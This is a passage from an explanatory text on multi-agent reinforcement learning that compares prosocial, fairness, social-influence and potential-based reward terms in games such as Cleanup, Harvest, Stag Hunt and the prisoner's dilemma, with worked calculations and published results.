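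| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | −0.1 | 0.34 | 553.4 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 2.0 | 0.40 | 658.7 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

In Cleanup, the populations in which every agent had a target of 45 degrees earned about 1, hardly better than the selfish ones. Their reward contained a prosocial term, yet an observer would have seen no useful cooperation and might have concluded that the agents were selfish. The worked example suggests that this happened because equal rewards satisfy a 45-degree target, even when nobody cleans and everyone earns nothing. The weight of the term may also have been too low for these agents, because McKee and colleagues chose it by testing values on populations of altruists. But a higher weight would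 not have removed the equilibrium in which everybody defects.

In the populations with a 90-degree target, every agent had the same altruistic objective, but a small share of each population took most of the reward while the rest supported them. McKee and colleagues attribute this split to the structure of the objective, since some agents have to eat the apples even when all of them try to leave the apples to others. Some agents came to earn their training reward mostly from apples and others mostly from meeting the target. An observer would have described the first group as egoists and the second as altruists, although every agent had the same reward code.

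Mohamed and colleagues found a similar split with a different prosocial term, which rewarded each of five agents in Cleanup for the others' average success. The group harvested 1,530 apples. The richest agent ate a third of them and did almost no cleaning. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

Equality is also a poor guide to agents' preferences. In HarvestPatch, the purely selfish populations scored 0.90 on equality because their members had equal access to the apples and exhausted them together, while the altruists scored 0.29.

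When agents' rewards differ, their behaviour can reflect the difference. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population per game, each with a mean target of 75 degrees, and recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and tended to set off for the river while more apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept a greater distance from others, which prevents several agents from stripping the same patch. These are averages within two populations chosen for their success, so they are not enough to infer a single agent's target from its behaviour. In a Cleanup population where almost no agents clean, cleaning would vary too little to reveal much about targets.

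In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other games, using the linear form of the reward. They trained four agents with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees in grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Before each encounter, an agent collects green or red tokens, which determine how likely it is to cooperate or defect. In all three games, agents with larger angles collected a larger share of green tokens, while four selfish agents trained in the same way behaved similarly to one another.

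They also used a five-player game with mushrooms of several colours. A blue mushroom gives no reward to the agent that eats it and divides 0.75 among the others. An orange one reduces its eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys red mushrooms, which benefit only the agent that eats them. Agents with high angles ate more blue and green mushrooms, which benefit others, while agents with low or negative angles ate the red and even the orange ones. Eating a blue mushroom resembles giving a gift in the Dictate game, but it can also lead to new mushrooms growing later, so a patient selfish agent might have some reason to eat one.

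### Altruism and fairness in one reward

Altruism alone tended to produce a few workers who supported the rest, and fairness alone could leave everyone equally poor. Wei and colleagues tried to avoid both outcomes with the combined formula from the worked example. They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Each agent weighted its own return at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, with the fairness setting $\rho$ at 0.2. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

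| Reward | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |

In the last two rows, one pair of agents learned from purely selfish rewards and the other from a fully shared reward, yet every run of both ended with one cleaner and one free rider. Even a selfish agent cleans if nobody else will, and agents that share one reward gain equally whoever eats, so they have no reason to divide the work evenly. The shared reward led to more cleaning and a higher group reward, but an observer who saw only who cleaned and who ate could not tell the pairs apart.

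The result also depended on the game's difficulty. When the cleaning beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs with the combined reward, and in three with inequity aversion. The other two rewards still produced one cleaner and one free rider every time.

Wei and colleagues then varied the two parts of the formula separately. Putting more weight on the partner increased cleaning, but at the extreme both rewards and work became very unequal. A stronger fairness setting divided the work more evenly without changing the total much. In Harvest, where they trained each method with a single random seed, agents trained on the combined reward again earned the most, 0.72 per step against 0.49 for selfish agents. The selfish pair had the higher equality score, 0.99 against 0.96, but two agents that strip a field together can end up with equal shares without preferring equality.

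Unlike the running totals in the inequality penalty, this formula uses future rewards. A cleaner that will soon have apples therefore does not count as poor, which avoids the misjudgement that stopped agents from eating in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. Xu and colleagues make a similar choice in their 2026 extension of altruism to Markov games. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus a weight $\alpha$ times the logarithms of the others' returns:

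$$J_i = \log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

With two agents and a weight of 0.5, an agent's objective is about 6.91 if both can expect a return of 100, and about 6.69 if it can expect 180 and its partner 20. The equal split therefore scores higher. With a linear prosocial reward of the same weight, the unequal split would score higher, at 190 against 150. The logarithm makes the agent give up 80 points of its own return to reach equality, although the formula contains no explicit penalty for inequality.

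### A selfish reason to add a prosocial term

A designer may add care for others to an agent's reward without wanting an altruistic agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied Stag Hunts, in which two players earn a high payoff if both hunt, but a player who hunts alone does badly. Players can instead forage, which is safe. Selfish learners often settle on foraging because a little doubt that the partner will hunt makes hunting too risky, and each failed hunt adds to the doubt.

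Suppose joint hunting pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability $q$ of at least 0.75:

$$2q - 2(1-q) \;\geq\; 1$$

Now let the player count both players' payoffs equally, half each. Joint hunting is still worth 2 and joint foraging 1. If only one of them hunts, the average is −0.5 whichever player it is. The condition becomes

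$$2q - 0.5(1-q) \;\geq\; -0.5q + 1(1-q)$$

which gives $q \geq 0.375$. The prosocial player is willing to hunt at half the confidence. Its partner then sees more hunting, becomes more confident and starts to hunt as well, so both earn 2 instead of 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-player Stag Hunts of this kind, more care for the partner in either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. A designer interested only in the agent's own environment reward can therefore have good reason to make it care about its partner's.

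In the simple two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the success of a joint project depends on the least hard-working of five players, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

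The effect of making one agent prosocial also depended on what agents encountered while learning. In one grid game, players can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures and gives both players 2. Agents that move at random often come across mature plants, so a partner easily learns to wait, and one prosocial agent was enough to help. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag runs towards the nearest agent. Early in training it usually met one agent alone, so that agent learned to avoid it, and a single prosocial agent made little difference.

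An agent's cooperation may depend on a social term in another agent's reward. The selfish partner in a successful Stag Hunt hunts stag even though its own reward has no social term. Madhushani and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a selfish agent against fixed partners. In the Stag Hunt, the agent always defected after training with selfish partners, but after training with partners of varied social value orientation, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected regardless of which partners it had trained with.

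What happens if a designer later removes the prosocial term and lets the agents keep learning also depends on the game. Once both agents hunt in a Stag Hunt, hunting is also the best choice for a selfish agent, so they can keep hunting without the term. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that had been cooperating would have reason to start defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent risks being exploited in such a dilemma, so a designer who cares only about that agent's own payoff would have less reason to add the term there.

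## Rewards for influencing others

Fairness and prosocial terms require a record of what every agent earns, which may not be available. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed a social term that needs only the agents' actions. An agent earns a bonus when its action changes what another agent is likely to do. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with this bonus collected more apples than those without it, and one agent acted as if it wanted to keep the others informed.

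### How the bonus works

The training reward adds an influence bonus $c_i$ to the environment reward, each with its own weight:

$$u_i = \eta\, r_i + \mu\, c_i$$

Suppose agent $i$ can see the apple field in Cleanup and agent $j$ can't, but $j$ can see what $i$ does. The algorithm calculates the bonus in four steps.

1. Agent $i$ acts, say by walking towards the field. Given this action, $j$ will head for the field with probability 0.9 and stay at the river with probability 0.1.
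2. The algorithm replaces $i$'s action with a counterfactual one, an action that $i$ could have taken but didn't. If $i$ had stood still, $j$ would have headed for the field with probability 0.3.
3. It averages $j$'s probabilities over all of $i$'s possible actions, weighted by how likely $i$ was to take each. If $i$ walks to the field a third of the time, the average is $0.9/3 + 0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.5$. This is $j$'s marginal policy, which describes what $j$ would do on average if $i$'s action were unknown.
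4. It measures how far $j$'s probabilities given the actual action are from the marginal policy.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With several other agents, the bonus is the sum of the divergences:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_i, s_j)\, \ln \frac{p(a_j \mid a_i, s_j)}{p(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

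Here $s_j$ is the situation as $j$ sees it. In the example, walking to the field earns $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, and standing still earns about 0.08. Both values are in nats because the logarithm is natural.

Agent $i$'s average bonus is $0.37/3 + 0.08 \times 2/3 \approx 0.18$ nats, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, the amount by which knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately so that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

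The bonus $c_i$ does not include either agent's apples. Agent $i$ would earn the same bonus if $j$ responded, with the same probabilities, by walking away from the field. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) says the agent earns the reward "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

### A partner that copies

A simple case shows what the bonus favours by itself. Suppose the partner always copies the agent's last move, and the agent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Once the agent has moved, the partner's next move is certain. Without that knowledge, the partner would cooperate with probability $q$. Cooperating therefore earns $-\ln q$ and defecting earns $-\ln(1-q)$, so the expected bonus is

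$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q) \ln (1-q)$$

This is the entropy of the agent's own behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

| Probability of cooperating | Bonus for cooperating | Bonus for defecting | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The expected bonus peaks at 0.693 nats when the agent cooperates half the time. An agent that always cooperates or always defects earns no bonus. The rarer action earns a larger bonus, so an agent that cooperates nine times in ten has a reason to defect more often. A partner that always did the opposite of the agent's last move would produce the same bonuses, and one that cooperated unconditionally would produce none.

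The bonus can even make an agent less cooperative than selfishness would. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing the copying partner earns an average environment reward of

$$3q^2 + 5q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + 3q - q^2$$

per round. This is highest at $q = 1$, so a patient selfish agent limited to a fixed probability would always cooperate. If the influence bonus is added with a weight of 1, the best probability falls to about 0.8. A smaller weight makes defections rarer but never removes them entirely, because the bonus for a defection grows without limit as defections become rare. An observer might put the occasional defections down to spite or greed, but they cost the agent environment reward and leave its partner worse off only as a side effect.

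### Signalling by moving or standing still

Jaques and colleagues first tested the bonus in groups of five agents, some of which were influencers. The influencers chose their actions first at each step, and the others could take those actions into account. The researchers compared these groups with agents trained on environment reward alone, using A3C, a standard learning algorithm. A second comparison group, the visible-actions baseline, could also see other agents' actions but earned no bonus. Seeing the actions helped, but adding the bonus eventually led to significantly higher collective reward in both games.

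In a successful Cleanup group with a single influencer, the other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but the influencer stood still except to fetch one. When it moved towards an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, the neighbour became more likely to head that way too. When it stayed away from the field, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees.

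The copying example suggests why such a code earns the influencer a bonus. The influencer's actions have to be hard for its neighbours to predict, and the neighbours have to respond to them. Random moves would be hard to predict, but neighbours looking for apples would have little reason to respond. An influencer that reacts to apples only it can see meets both conditions.

The influencer earned its bonus for changing the other agents' actions, and would have earned as much for sending them the wrong way if they had responded as strongly. Its signals helped them find apples, but that doesn't show that it wanted to inform them. An observer can conclude that the influencer's movements carried information and that its neighbours used it. The neighbours' attention is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the best Cleanup setting Jaques and colleagues also gave the influence bonus to the four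 agents being influenced. Those agents therefore earned reward for responding, as well as for any apples they found.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes this bonus as giving agents "a taste for social influence". That is accurate if a preference means what an agent is rewarded for. The paper also says that added reward terms can make selfish agents "care about one another". That describes this bonus poorly, because an agent can earn it without anyone else benefiting.

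In a smaller experiment, an apparent rescue is ambiguous in the same way. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open it or eat apples, which never ran out. Agents trained without the bonus never opened the box after training. An agent with the bonus opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward jumped when it did. Freeing the other agent did not reduce the supply of apples, so the rescuer lost little more than the time needed to open the box. It also gained a neighbour whose actions it could affect, which is enough to explain the rescue without assuming that it cared about the trapped agent.

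### Do messages have to be helpful?

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages avoid this problem. In their second experiment, each agent sent one of a small set of symbols with no built-in meaning at every step, and all the others received it at the next step. Each agent had one policy for moving and another for sending messages. The movement policy was trained only on environment reward, while the message policy could also be trained on the influence bonus.

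The argument is that a listener can ignore any message and its movement policy learns only from its own apples and fines, so it should respond to a message only if doing so helps it earn more. A speaker would then gain influence only by sending messages that are useful to the listener.

Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a listener that can't see it has to choose a side. The speaker names each side half the time. If its messages are right 60 per cent of the time, the listener does best by always following them. The speaker then determines every choice and gets the maximum bonus of 0.693 nats. It would get the same bonus if it were always right, although the listener would then find the apple every time instead of 60 per cent of the time. If the speaker were wrong 60 per cent of the time, a well-trained listener would do the opposite of what it said, and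 the bonus would again be 0.693. The bonus would be zero only if the messages carried no information.

So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a well-trained listener does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring the speaker. Individual messages can still mislead it. During training, the listener may start following a more accurate speaker sooner, but once it always follows, the formula provides no further bonus for accuracy. Messages that help the listener also don't necessarily help the group. In Harvest, a message that led a listener to the last apple in an area would help the listener but leave everyone with fewer apples later.

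Jaques and colleagues add the condition that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose influence over time. In a single encounter, the listener would have no chance to learn that the messages were unreliable. A speaker that also earns environment reward may have a reason to mislead a rival about where the apples are.

The experiment gives some support to the claim that listeners benefited. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the more messages influenced an agent, the more environment reward it tended to earn, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the settings differed between runs, and agents that learned well for other reasons might both earn more and respond more to messages, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the extra reward came from listening. Influence was also rare, with an agent's influence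 exceeding its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps.

In Cleanup, the best results came when the message policy received no environment reward. Its weight $\eta$ was 0 and the influence weight $\mu$ was 2.752. The same agent's movement policy learned only from apples and fines. The two policies therefore had completely different rewards, but someone who watched this agent collect apples and send useful messages would naturally look for one set of preferences behind both. Jaques and colleagues cite researchers who treat children's ability to influence a partner through communication as evidence of a capacity for shared goals. That inference doesn't carry over to a message policy rewarded only for influence.

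### Learning to predict the others

In the first experiment, the algorithm read the other agents' action probabilities directly from their policies. In the third, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that learned to predict what the others would do next. An agent could then estimate its influence by using this network to predict how the others would have reacted to a different action. All five agents could now earn the bonus, and none needed access to another's policy or reward.

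The bonus in this version depends on predicted influence, so an agent with a poor model could earn reward for effects it didn't have. To limit such errors, the researchers gave the bonus only for influence on agents within view. They note that this might encourage agents to stay close together. An observer could mistake that for a preference for company, when agents stay close because they lose the bonus if the others are out of view.

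The table shows the final collective reward in each experiment, along with the score that Jaques and colleagues cite for inequity-averse agents.

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| With inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| With influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| With influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| With influence estimated by a learned model | 392 | 588 |

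Every version of the bonus beat plain A3C, but no version beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, each run with five random seeds, so they show what the method can achieve after tuning. The advantage over the baselines remained when the researchers averaged over the five best settings. They also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer harvester raised the group's total. In the first experiment, they increased the weight of the bonus gradually, over 20 million to 350 million steps, so agents trained for less time might have learned from a much weaker bonus.

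### Replications and later versions

Attempts to repeat the results with other learning algorithms have found much smaller effects. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) tested several added rewards in Cleanup and Harvest with the PPO algorithm and found no conclusive evidence that they changed the outcome. Heemskerk did not tune PPO's settings, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without the added rewards. The public code for the two games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* by Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019), also includes results only for untuned PPO, and its documentation says A3C "remains untested".

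Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, did tune their PPO agents and rewarded all five for influencing any agent they could see. In Cleanup, the bonus improved only marginally on environment reward alone. It did about as well as a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly rather than for influencing others. In Harvest, the bonus made no substantial difference. These agents trained for at most a million steps, a small fraction of the time that Jaques and colleagues took just to phase in their bonus. The result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it raises the possibility that some of the benefit comes from better exploration. Agents with varied social value orientations did far better in Cleanup within the same limit, so a million steps were enough for some social terms to work.

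Later researchers have mostly changed what counts as influence. The original bonus rewards any change in another agent's behaviour, whereas *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) rewards an agent for helping its teammates' expected returns reach their targets, so the formula includes the teammates' rewards. In a task where two agents have to push a heavy box together, agents trained with the paper's full method, which also rewards exploration, scored 147 on average over ten runs, against 87 with the original bonus.

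*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows how rewarding coordination can trap a team in a mediocre solution. In its game, two agents earn 11 if both rescue target A, 7 if both rescue B and 5 if both rescue C. If one goes to A and the other to B, they lose 30, so once both have settled on B, neither can switch to A alone without incurring that loss. Two methods that maximise mutual information, though not in exactly the form that Jaques and colleagues use, ended up rescuing B or C more often than Li and colleagues' own method, which strengthens the link between actions and situations in episodes that went well and weakens it in those that went badly.

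*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observation that strong influence can reduce a team's reward. It estimates how an agent's action changes its teammates' situations over several steps, then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected. In a game where agents chase prey, removing this multiplier lowered the final return from 57.6 to 47.3. On three StarCraft combat maps, the average win rate was 75.6 per cent without any influence bonus, 84.4 per cent with the bonus alone and 88.8 per cent with both the bonus and the multiplier. Rewarding influence therefore helped even without the multiplier in these team games, where all agents share the environment reward.

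The multiplier depends on the whole team's performance, and Yu and colleagues say that it does not measure an individual agent's contribution. An agent that hinders a teammate can therefore still earn a bonus if the rest of the team is doing well at that moment.

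## How potential-based shaping differs

Fairness, prosocial and influence terms can all change which behaviour earns the most reward. In single-agent learning, this was an unwanted side effect of bonuses meant only to speed up learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, and a robot cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced a form of added reward that avoids the problem, because its total doesn't depend on what the agent does. An agent trained with such a term may cooperate, but the term can't have made cooperation the best choice.

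### The telescoping sum

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the discounted change in potential on top of its environment reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

$$\left[\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma \left[\gamma \Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2 \left[\gamma \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

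The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the agent gains at the first step cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ it loses at the second, and so on through the telescoping sum. After $T$ steps, only $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

The total shaping reward depends only on where the agent started. An agent riding a bicycle in circles would lose on one side of the circle whatever it gained on the other. A policy that beat another by 3 points before shaping still wins by 3 points afterwards, so the best policies stay the best.

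The argument carries over to Markov games. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) hold the other agents' policies fixed and compare the policies available to one agent. Shaping lowers the return of each policy by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so it doesn't change whether the agent can gain by switching. This holds for every agent, so the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, however many agents receive shaping.

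### What the necessity result means

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way and added a converse: if a shaping term does not have the potential form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

Their proof constructs such a game from three states. A player in state 1 can go to state 3 directly or by way of state 2. Suppose the environment gives 1 point for the direct route and none for the detour, while the added term gives 2 points more, after discounting, for the detour than for the direct route. The direct route is better by 1 point until the term is added, which makes the detour better by 1 point. If the game ended in state 3 with a potential of zero, a potential-based term could not cause this change, because it would add the same discounted total to both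 routes.

The converse means that a term without the potential form is not guaranteed to preserve the equilibria of every game, though it may preserve those of a particular game. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a prosocial weight of 0.2 leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. In a two-player game where the rewards always add up to a constant $C$, any prosocial weight below 1 preserves the equilibria, because $r_i + w(C - r_i)$ just rescales $r_i$ and adds a constant. The single-agent theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* has the same qualification, because other added terms may lead to worse policies unless the designer can assume more about the task.

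### A potential as a starting estimate

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state, and corrects them after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives shaping from a fixed potential $\Phi$ with one that receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its Q-values for state $s$. Given the same experience, both agents correct their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values, which is true of nearly all the usual rules.

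In this setting, putting a high potential on mutual cooperation is equivalent to starting the agent off with a high estimate of the reward that follows it. The agent then revises that estimate based on the environment reward. This is closer to giving the agent an optimistic belief than a taste for cooperation. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning at once.

### An example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

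One example is the repeated game with the same payoffs and $\gamma = 0.9$, where the state records what both players did in the last round. The potential is 10 if both cooperated in that round and 0 otherwise, including at the start.

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Enter mutual cooperation | $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ |
| Stay in mutual cooperation | $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ |
| Leave mutual cooperation | $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ |

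Two players who always cooperate each gain 9 in the first round and lose 1 in every later round. Discounted to the start, the later losses add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, so the total is 0. If they cooperate once and then stop, each gains 9 and loses 10 one round later. That loss also discounts to 9, so the total is again 0.

For comparison, the next table gives a player's discounted total when each round of mutual cooperation earns an ordinary bonus of 3 and the partner always cooperates.

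| Player's policy | Environment reward | With the potential | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| Always defect | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Exploiting this partner remains the best policy under the potential, by the same margin as before, whereas the bonus makes cooperating best. Yet in the first round the potential adds more reward for cooperating than the bonus does, since cooperating yields $3 + 9 = 12$ immediately and defecting yields 5. An agent that has not yet learned about the later deductions may therefore cooperate for a while, and an observer who stopped training at that point could mistake this temporary cooperation for settled behavior.

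### Why social terms lack the potential form

An added term can have the potential form only if its discounted total is the same for every way of playing from a given start. The social terms fail this requirement in the repeated game, as the totals for one player show:

| Added term | Both always cooperate | Both always defect | Player always exploits a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 10 on mutual cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
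| Inequity aversion, both weights 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Prosocial weight of 0.8 | 24 | 8 | 0 |

The influence bonus is not potential-based either, because its discounted total depends on the agent's policy. Against the partner that copies the agent's last move, an agent that chooses at random collects 0.693 nats per round, for a discounted total of about 6.9, while one that always cooperates collects nothing.

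Potential-based shaping differs from other added reward terms in its formula, but it can have the same subject. For example, a designer could create a potential-based fairness term by setting $\Phi$ to minus the gap between the agents' running totals of recent reward, as long as the state includes those totals. The agent would then lose reward whenever the gap widened and recover it as the gap closed. If the agents started out equal, the term would add up to zero however unequal they became along the way, so it might guide learning but could not make it worthwhile for an agent to permanently give up reward for an equal split.

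*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping with potentials on states doesn't change the game's equilibria. If the designer instead gives each player the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, so the agents are playing a different game. The sum corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1, above the 2/3 at which cooperation becomes dominant with the payoffs used here.

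### Same equilibria, different outcomes

With one agent, the theorem's guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies covers most of what matters, because every optimal policy earns the same expected return. But a game can have several equilibria of very different quality, and shaping can affect which one the learners reach.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small coordination game for two Q-learning agents. The first agent chooses whether they go to a safe state, where the reward is 9, or to a state where the reward is 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Matching actions and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match is not, because the first agent would do better by choosing the safe state.

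The agents ended up matching in 72 of 100 runs without shaping, in every run with a potential that rose along the path to matching, and in no run with a potential that rose along the path to failing to match. In that last case, they settled on the safe state, which is an equilibrium of the original game, rather than learning to fail. They got there in about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping.

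Devlin and Kudenko also trained a group of agents with ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for failing to match there. Those agents did learn to fail, because failing was worth $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$, while matching was worth $10 + 10 = 20$ and playing safe was worth 9.

Matching is each agent's best reply on the environment reward alone, as long as its partner matches too, which explains why neither agent stops matching. The potential helps to explain how they came to match, since more than a quarter of the runs without shaping ended in a different outcome. An observer who saw only the agents that always matched, and then found the added term in their reward, might wrongly assume that they matched because the term rewarded them for it.

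Potential-based shaping does not change a game's equilibria, so it cannot make cooperation stable in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt or a repeated game, cooperation is already an equilibrium, and a potential can make the learners more or less likely to settle on it.

### Shaping towards cooperation in the repeated dilemma

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a potential to do this. Despite the name, their "social reward shaping" does not reward an agent for its partner's reward. They set the payoff for defecting on a cooperator at 4 instead of 5, kept the others at 3, 1 and 0, and let each player remember only the last round. They checked all 16 fixed strategies that use this one-round memory and found three that are a best reply to themselves after every possible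 history: always defecting, grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise.

Pavlov earned by far the most when paired with itself, so Babes and colleagues used the value of each state under Pavlov as that state's potential. If both players always followed Pavlov, that value would be 30 after a round in which they made the same choice and 28 after a round in which they didn't. Mutual defection gets the same high potential as mutual cooperation because two Pavlov players both cooperate in the round after it.

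Whether Pavlov is an equilibrium depends on the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which is 4 here. A Pavlov player who defects once gets 4, then 1 when both players defect, and then cooperation resumes. At $\gamma = 0.9$ those two rounds are worth 4.9, compared with 5.7 for continuing to cooperate. If the payoff were 5, they would be worth 5.9, and Pavlov would no longer be an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues note that the players would then need to remember two rounds to sustain a mutually beneficial equilibrium of this type.

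They ran each pairing 1,000 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged the rewards over the last 5,000. The figures are the learner's rewards per round:

| Learner | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against an unconditional cooperator: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

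Shaping made poor outcomes rarer, but it hardly changed the typical run and slightly lowered the reward in good runs. Babes and colleagues add that the benefit depends on the learning rates. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead of leading it towards cooperation.

The last column is more informative about preferences. Against a partner that always cooperates, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned almost the maximum of 4, the same as the agent without shaping. On these payoffs, a prosocial weight above 1/3 or a guilt weight above 1/4 would have made cooperating the better choice. The shaped agent therefore exploited this partner as a selfish agent would, even though it had helped establish cooperation with another learner.

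### Choosing among equilibria on purpose

*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) points out that a fixed potential may lead agents to a worse equilibrium. It has the designer search for the added term that steers the learners to the best equilibrium, without changing the set of equilibria.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) found in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* that a term without the potential form can have a similar effect. Two households each want to run an appliance at the same cheap hour, but doing so raises the price for both, so they would do better by taking turns. Perera and colleagues added a bonus for an agent that gives up its preferred hour when costs also fall for the rest of the population. The bonus did not change the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In these equilibria, the households either both insist on the cheap hour or take turns.

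The bonus still changed the outcome of learning. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which better-performing strategies spread. When players gave the next round only about half the weight of the current one, most of the 1,000 simulations without the bonus ended with everyone insisting on the cheap hour. With the bonus, the populations learned to take turns. So even if a bonus leaves the pure equilibria unchanged, that does not show that the agents would have cooperated without it.

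### How the guarantee fails in practice

The sum telescopes as intended only if the final step, the kind of potential and the discount factor are all right. An error in any of these can turn a harmless term into one that rewards particular behavior.

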